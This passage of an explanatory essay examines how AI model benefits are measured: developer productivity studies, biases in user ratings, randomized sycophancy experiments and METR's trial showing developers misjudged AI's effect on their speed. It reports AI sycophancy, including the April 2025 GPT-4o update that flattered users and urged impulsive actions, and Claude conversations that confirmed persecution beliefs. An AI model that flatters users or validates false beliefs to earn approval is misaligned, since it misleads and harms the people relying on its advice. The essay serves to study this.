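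The scorecard is much better than counting active users, since it includes failures and the cost of fixing them. But it doesn't compare the results with doing the work without AI. Suppose a legal team spends $3,000 in total and ends up with 100 properly reviewed contracts, or $30 each. The team saved $2,000 if its lawyers would have reviewed them for $50 each without AI, but lost $500 if they would have done it for $25 each. Counting the contracts that AI "helped" with has the same weakness as attribution.

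The choice of what to count also matters. Software illustrates this well because developers leave records at every stage of production. After writing and committing code, a developer usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. Eventually somebody packages the program as a release for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, partly because current non-adopters might be using AI without leaving a public trace.

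| What they counted | Increase after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | about 1,600% |
| Files changed | about 290% |
| Commits | about 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | about 50% |
| Releases | about 30% |

The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents, which could not publish releases. An analyst could report that AI made these developers 17, 2.8 or 1.3 times as productive, depending on which row the analyst used.

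Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work needed at each stage. Extra code is of limited use if nobody has time to review it. In their model, if output at one stage grows to A times its old level while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28 and the formula gives 1.54, a predicted rise of 54% in files changed. The measured rise was 51%. Applying the formula at each later stage predicts a 9% rise in releases, compared with 10% in the data. The researchers chose the numbers 0.75 and −3 to fit these results, so the close match isn't independent support for the model. But the formula shows how strong a bottleneck can be, since even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Newer agents did better than the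 model predicted at several stages, probably because they also do some of the later work.

Released software helps people only if they use it. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise, measured by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people just haven't found them. Either way, a 180% increase in commits is very weak evidence that software users are better off.

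### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen 109%, from 21.2 to 44.3.

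Not all of that was due to AI. Early adopters had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they started, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record. They also adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. In their main estimate, AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, put the average increase since adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are confident that AI raised output but much less sure of the size of the increase.

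The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers probably didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Fewer reversals could therefore mean that developers made fewer mistakes or that fewer people looked for them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show how much the added code was worth. Each reviewer's load also roughly doubled, and measures of the code writer's output don't include that extra work.

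### Comparing users of the same model

A company may want to know whether a better model causes people to use its assistant more. Comparing usage before and after a release is unreliable because a new version usually arrives with advertising and press coverage. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, by Tribbia (2026) of Google, proposes separating the effect of model quality from the effects of this publicity by comparing people who use the same version for different kinds of task.

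Suppose human raters give a new version 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing gets an average quality of 0.8 × 4.41 + 0.2 × 3.77 = 4.28. Someone with the opposite mix gets 3.90. Both saw the same launch and publicity, so if the coder becomes more active than the writer, the difference in quality may be the reason. The method fixes each person's mix of tasks using several weeks of earlier data, so that people who move to coding because it improved don't distort the comparison.

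The comparison assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both what people use the assistant for and how active they are. This is doubtful, because programmers differ from novelists in many ways. For example, if employers started pushing programmers to use AI in the same month as the launch, programmers would become more active whether or not the model had improved. The method adjusts for subscription type and earlier activity, but that would not remove the effect of the employers' push.

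Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users, with a known effect of quality built into the data. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on active days, and about all of it after a correction for errors in measuring people's task mix. This shows that the calculation works when the assumption holds, but it can't show that the assumption holds for real users, because the simulation was built to satisfy it.

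The outcomes are active days, the chance of leaving and session length, so even a perfect estimate would not show whether people benefited. The method also compares better and worse quality among people who all have the assistant, so it cannot show how they would do without one.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Usage data doesn't show what would have happened without AI, but a model can read conversations and estimate it. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and judge how long each task had taken and how long a skilled person would have needed without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average and that AI had cut this by about 80%. For example, teachers' curriculum planning took 11 minutes instead of an estimated 4.5 hours.

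Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude saw only a title and a short description. But this tests only half of the calculation. The transcripts don't include the time people spend checking and correcting the answer after they close the chat. The teacher in the example may have spent the rest of the afternoon rewriting the plan. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes a loss of time, though often with older models.

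METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. Their estimated speed-ups on tasks done with the coding tool Claude Code ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on how much more productive the staff became, for two main reasons:

- People give AI the tasks it does well. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets through 2.5 times as much work that day, not four times.
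- People do things with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, work that would not have existed without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. If a tool builds in ten minutes something that would have taken a day, but that nobody would have spent a day on, it hasn't saved a day.

METR had checked the model's estimates against only 34 human estimates, and the two typically differed by a factor of two to three. METR had not yet compared the method with a randomized trial.

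### Why medicine does better

Medical researchers have often found that observational studies agree, on average, with randomized trials of the same treatments. Hormone therapy after the menopause is one well-known exception. Women who took it had less heart disease than women who didn't, but a large trial found that the therapy did not protect against heart disease.

Medical researchers have several advantages over researchers who study assistants. They can often compare patients who take two different drugs for the same illness. Doctors choose between the drugs partly for reasons they write down, the drugs stay the same for years, and hospitals record heart attacks and deaths whichever drug a patient took. People decide from one minute to the next whether to use an assistant, for reasons nobody records, and the models change every few months. If the company that runs the assistant has data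 on results, they cover only the people who used it. Even Facebook's detailed records of its users didn't explain well enough why people saw an ad when they did.

Some workplaces are closer to the medical case. Suppose a company installs an assistant in its call centres one at a time, in an order that depends on technicians' availability, and every centre already records whether customers' problems get solved. An analyst could then compare the centres that have the assistant with those still waiting for it, without relying on each worker's decision about when to use it.

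## What do user ratings of an assistant measure?

Companies that run assistants can also ask users whether an answer was good. The simplest way is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In a pairwise comparison, the assistant shows two answers to the same question and the user picks the better one. In a satisfaction survey, users score a whole conversation, perhaps from 1 to 5, for how helpful, trustworthy or enjoyable it was.

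User ratings record what a person thought of an answer soon after reading it. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the answer helped, because people also approve of answers that merely agree with them, and they usually rate an answer before they know the outcome.

### Who gives ratings, and when

Most people never rate an assistant's responses. In data from a coding assistant called Cider Chat, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found ratings on about 200 turns (0.6% of the total), in 2% of conversations. Those who do leave ratings are mostly very pleased or very annoyed. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), this can make the average rating differ from the system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points.

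Ratings can greatly understate how many users are satisfied if dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. Suppose 1,000 people each get an answer, and 100 of them love it, 800 find it adequate and 100 dislike it. If 10% of those who love it and 1% of those who find it adequate click thumbs-up, while 20% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down, the company receives 18 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of users found the answer adequate or better. If a redesign made the buttons more prominent, so that 5% of those who found the answer adequate clicked thumbs-up and the other rates stayed the same, positive ratings would rise to 71% without any change in the answers.

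Statistical corrections can help if the company knows enough about how often happy and unhappy users give ratings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* reports that, in simulations where the true quality was known, the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points and a corrected estimate by 4 to 13. But the correction started from information about how often happy users give ratings and how much more often unhappy users do, which a real company would have to find out.

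Companies can also look for opinions in what users type next, such as "that's not what I asked". This covers far more people, since Cider Chat's developers sent a follow-up message in about two thirds of conversations. But these messages are hard to interpret, because a complaint may stem from a badly worded question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as useful for understanding users but noisy as training data.

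Even if every user left a rating, the ratings would come too early to reflect most consequences. Ana gave her cover letter a thumbs-up three weeks before the company decided. If the company had rejected her because of the letter, she would probably never have found out, and she would have had little reason to change her rating. If an assistant tells somebody that a mole is harmless, they may feel relieved and click thumbs-up months before a doctor finds that it isn't.

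Developers also use ratings to train models. A model writes answers, a scoring system based partly on people's ratings or choices grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model can therefore learn to flatter people if they favor flattering answers.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. These are forms of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

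The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a change in how the model used its memory of past chats. It also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward signals, the scores that steer training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't determine how much each change contributed.

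Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with people who still have the old one. OpenAI uses these tests to compare thumbs ratings, pairwise preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good numbers, and it chose to release the update. The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's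 standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B tests were randomized, so selection bias doesn't explain the good results. People probably did like the new version better, at least at first. But the tests measured approval and use, and OpenAI needed to know whether the model gave good advice to people who were angry, frightened or about to do something rash. Testing the update on ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely and strengthened the case for releasing it, but it still wouldn't have shown whether the advice was good.

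OpenAI also used the same kind of thumbs data to train the model and to judge the result. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved, so the test could not provide an independent check.

User feedback helped OpenAI after the release, as the company monitored it and other signals over the weekend. But by then the update had reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

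### How users rate conversations that could harm them

To find out whether users notice when a conversation is bad for them, researchers need a way to identify such conversations without using the ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) developed one for Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly looked for "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They graded the potential for each effect as none, mild, moderate or severe.

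| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

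The researchers applied this scheme to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst examples, Claude treated a technical glitch or a coincidence as proof that someone was persecuting the user, or wrote romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges.

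Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for each kind of conversation with the share in the whole sample. They also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, or regretting a message that Claude had written.

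| Kind of distortion | Share of thumbs-up where there was moderate or severe potential | Share of thumbs-up where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above average | above average |
| Value judgments | above average | well below average |
| Actions | above average | well below average |

The rows probably differ in the last column because some users had realized that something was wrong and others hadn't. Most of the people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied. People who regretted sending a message knew that it had gone badly, and some told Claude so. The low ratings for actions and value judgments are partly a product of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. Even so, the ratings reflected only the harm that users had recognized.

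The results for disempowerment potential are harder to interpret. A high rating may just mean that Claude did what the user wanted. Someone who asks for help wording a breakup message, sends it unchanged and clicks thumbs-up may be glad of it for years, and the label "disempowerment potential" doesn't show that they will regret it. The data also don't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. But the pattern was similar across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

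High ratings for these conversations don't necessarily make a trained model worse. Developers often train with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to pick the best. This didn't much change the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the preference model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It didn't reward disempowering answers as strongly as the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

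### Experiments with agreeable assistants

The Claude.ai data can't show whether agreement itself caused the higher ratings. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable versions of an assistant.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved of it. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

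Across the experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher than the non-sycophantic ones. In the live conversations and one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, they were 13% more likely to expect to return with similar questions. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a summary of the research, adds that participants judged the two versions equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, believes that people know chatbots flatter them but don't realize that the flattery is making them more self-centred.

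These results show that approval and good judgment can move in opposite directions, but not that a sycophantic assistant left people worse off than no assistant. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI, and they left out a neutral version because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. Some of the gap could therefore have come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic. Also, nobody knew who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations. The experiments with imagined conflicts are stronger on this point because they used situations in which readers of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

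Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral version of an assistant by using a second model to remove any language that validated the user. They also made a challenging version that questioned the user's views. In one study, 500 people described a personal problem, talked briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance.

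People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to call it the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging version more often cited its objectivity. People who chose the sycophantic version were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, but a company that saw only the votes might conclude that its advice was the best.

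The researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, always with the same version. People who used the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful, and felt more understood by it, than people who used the neutral one. By the end, however, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their mood didn't detectably differ. The effect on social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

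In a further experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. One conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The questions differed from those in the Stanford experiments, but this result makes it more plausible that part of the effect in those experiments came from the disapproving assistant.

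People don't always rate an assistant higher when it flatters them more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with three versions given special instructions: an "objective" one that put accuracy first, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. The researchers tested each on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated that version from 1 to 5.

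| Version | Correct final answers under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.5 to 0.8 points below the ordinary version for respect, satisfaction and trust |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | reference |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | no significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | no significant difference from the ordinary version |

All four versions did about equally well on factual questions without pressure, so the instructions hadn't changed what the model knew. They had changed whether it stuck to a correct answer. But participants never saw those questions, and the policies they discussed had no correct answer, so the objective version's low ratings don't show that people prefer errors. Participants may have disliked how it expressed disagreement, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate its tone from its content.

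In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader that wasn't told which version each person had used scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average after revision, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. People who used the objective version added more words, but this had no detectable effect on quality. For a short email, it may not matter much whether feedback is blunt or kind, whether it comes from a person or an assistant.

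### Can sycophantic advice still help?

An assistant that flatters people may also tell them something they didn't know. To measure the combined effect of the flattery and the information, researchers need to compare the assistant with no assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made this comparison with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on personal preferences, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

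Each person made ten of these decisions. They first indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a lot or a little. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

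The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who started out leaning in opposite directions. If sycophancy drives people further towards their original view, the chats should have widened it. The chatbot lowered the final choice by 0.113 standard deviations among people leaning towards a higher number, such as a larger gift, and raised it by 0.103 among people leaning towards a lower number. The gap therefore shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size among people who decided alone.

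Moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement, since somebody who wants to give a stranger $2 may be right to do so. The decisions with correct answers are more informative. On those, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by a modest 0.12 standard deviations, even though it favoured the user's side of the argument. Conlon and Schwardmann think it still raised enough facts and counterarguments to outweigh its bias.

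Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and about two thirds gave less one-sided answers than their chatbot had, so it was not unusually restrained.

The more sycophantic version was less useful. It left the gap between the two groups about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra flattery cancelled the movement away from people's initial leanings. It also reduced errors less than the ordinary version did, though that difference was not always statistically significant. Yet it made people more certain they had chosen well, so their confidence was a poor guide to which version had helped them more.

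Their ratings were slightly better guides. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, but that difference could more easily be due to chance. They preferred the newer of two underlying models by a larger margin, rating it 0.18 points more useful. If this pattern held generally, a company that followed its users' ratings would have no reason to make its assistant more sycophantic.

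People also had some sense of when to ask for help. Before each decision except the last, participants said whether they would rather use a chatbot for it or save the chatbot for a later decision. They were more likely to want it for complex decisions, decisions with a correct answer, and decisions where they later rated the chat as more useful. Because participants rated usefulness themselves, the last result shows that they could predict their satisfaction, but not that they could predict where the chatbot would improve their decisions most.

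Cheng and colleagues found, as did Conlon and Schwardmann, that a more agreeable assistant leaves people closer to their starting position than a less agreeable one does. The studies used different comparisons, so one can show a benefit over no assistant without contradicting the other, which shows harm compared with a critical assistant. Judging by their ratings, people seem to dislike an assistant that openly disagrees with them but get little pleasure from one that flatters them more than usual. Ordinary assistants may already be about as agreeable as most people want.

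The topic probably matters too. People working on a tax calculation or an investment decision in a study that pays for good answers have a reason to want accurate information, and few of them have their self-respect at stake. People discussing an argument with a sister or a former partner have a stake in having been right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm in such cases. The chats in their study also lasted at most four minutes, which left little time for the escalating exchanges that appeared in the Claude.ai transcripts.

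### When ratings are informative

Ratings are most likely to reflect benefit when users can check an answer quickly and rate it afterwards. Somebody who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, can soon see whether the total is right, so if most people click thumbs-down on a new version's formulas, the formulas are probably bad. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied how soon people could check an answer. But it fits the Claude.ai ratings, which were low when users had already seen a message go wrong.

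Ratings are much less reliable when the result arrives late or only other people can see it. A person who gets advice about a quarrel can immediately judge whether the assistant was kind, but not how the other person will react. Bad advice can also change the standard a user judges it by. A user who comes to believe that colleagues are spying on him will give high marks to the assistant that agreed, and asking him to rate it again in a month may not help if he still believes they are.

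For many other questions, though, it would be better to ask users later. A company could ask Ana about her letter after the employer has replied, or ask someone with a medical question what the doctor found. Fewer people would answer, and those who did might not be typical, but they would know more about the result than they did when they first read the answer.

Checking ratings against retention is a poor way to tell whether they measure help. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model on the heart emojis that users attach to answers, a signal its developers chose partly because it correlated with users coming back. Both are proxies, and a flattering assistant could do well on both. Neither shows how users would have fared without the assistant.

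## Can users judge how much time an assistant saves them?

Companies can also ask users how much time an assistant saved them. Answering this is harder than rating a reply, because users have to imagine doing the same task without help.

Suppose Ana spends 40 minutes on her cover letter with the assistant and says it saved her an hour. She is claiming that the letter would have taken her 100 minutes alone. If it would really have taken 50, the assistant saved her 10 minutes, and if it would have taken 30, the assistant added 10 minutes. She may also misremember the 40 minutes, perhaps by forgetting how long she spent correcting her job title. Timing her work would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't show how long the letter would have taken without the assistant.

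### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared such estimates with results from a randomized trial. The study came from METR, the research group that also estimated time savings from its own staff's transcripts.

The 16 developers in the trial had spent an average of five years on their open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each of the 246 tasks was then randomly assigned to one of two conditions. On 136 tasks, developers could use any AI tool but didn't have to. On the other 110, they had to work without generative AI. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

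Because the developers defined their tasks before the draw, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The raw averages showed a 34% increase. But the developers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the increase to 19%. METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39% around that figure.

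| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Suppose a task took 119 minutes with AI. Based on the measured result, it would have taken about 100 minutes without AI. A developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8).

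The developers could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about how AI would affect the time either took. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Most of them had just done several tasks with AI and several without it, but nobody did the same task both ways, so nobody could compare the two directly.

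### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism. They could stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they didn't think it was doing so.

The other four explanations concern the tools and the work. The developers already knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help. The projects were large and complicated. The AI's suggestions were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of them and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay so that older data would still work. These explanations rest on interviews and comparisons within a small sample, and Becker and colleagues call them speculative.

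The evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease was mixed. Some said working with AI took less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. If people judge time partly by effort, easier work could seem faster. The developers would then have misjudged the time, but AI would still have helped them by making their work more pleasant.

For some tasks, the researchers could compare the developers' reported times with the length of their screen recordings. The reported times gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%, so inaccurate timekeeping doesn't explain the result.

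### Objections to the trial

One of the 16 developers later said they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also left out because they were hard to write up as neat tasks, although AI might have helped more with those. The researchers had asked for tasks of two hours or less, and other participants confirmed that theirs were smaller than usual.

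This is a good reason to doubt that AI slowed the developers' work as a whole. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they misjudged AI's effect, because the researchers asked how much AI had affected the time they spent on the tasks in the study. Some developers may have answered from their wider experience, including tasks they never submitted. Otherwise, those missing tasks can't explain why they misjudged the ones they submitted.

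Lack of practice is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the study had too few experienced users to settle the question. When the paper was published, only one developer was known to have more than 50 hours of experience, and that developer had worked roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer later reported having had over 100 hours of experience before the study began. AI had slowed that developer down, and the speed-up for the two combined was about zero.

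The researchers also paid participants $150 an hour, both with and without AI. Hourly pay gave participants no financial reason to hurry, but it would explain the slowdown only if it made them work more slowly when they had AI than when they didn't.

The sample was small and the interval almost includes zero, so the evidence that AI slowed the developers down is weaker than the evidence that they misjudged its effect. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, their average estimate would be off by 22 percentage points.

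The trial found a slowdown with the tools of early 2025. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than before, although its attempt to repeat the trial gave only weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful because Demirer and colleagues found far larger increases in code than in released software. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

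### Speed and value

As the transcripts from METR's staff showed, people use AI for some work they would otherwise have skipped, so even a perfect estimate of time saved can exaggerate the benefit. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, so the engineer finishes 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day. With AI, each takes one hour, so the engineer finishes 4 of each.

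METR assumes that the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), so each extra pull request adds less value if the number of documents stays the same. Under this assumption, the gain depends on which question is asked.

| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| How much more valuable is a day's work? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
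| How much longer would the new day's work have taken without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

An engineer who is asked how long today's work would have taken without AI can honestly answer that it would have taken three times as long. But without AI the engineer would not have written four pull requests in a day, and the day's work is only 2.24 times as valuable as it would have been.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about speed and value separately. One of the three value questions was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed and ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for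 the value questions.

METR treats these figures with caution. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI. The answers were fairly consistent with one another, but people can make the same errors. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect, or AI may have been less useful for their work.

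The researchers also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of a 10-fold or greater gain in value. They could see public work by two of these people and were confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have AI agents producing an impressive amount, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

METR still considers averages as high as 1.4 to 2 plausible, and values surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study otherwise. It also recommends asking managers about their employees' gains, since managers may be less biased. That might help in estimating value, but managers, like their employees, haven't seen the same month's work done without AI.

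### Comparing estimates with other records

If assistants save people a lot of time, the savings might appear in records that don't depend on memory. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including software development, teaching and accountancy. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

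Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4% if not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' earnings and hours changed after that date. By the end of 2024 they found no difference, even for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The method could detect some changes, since it showed that users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation.

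The reported savings may still have been real despite these results. Someone who finishes a report an hour early usually stays at work and does something else, and 85% of users said they spent saved time on other tasks. Their recorded hours wouldn't change, and their pay would rise only if the employer noticed and rewarded the extra work. The savings were also small for most people, averaging 3% in an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). If employers had passed on a quarter of that in pay, the 0.75% rise would have been too small for the study to detect.

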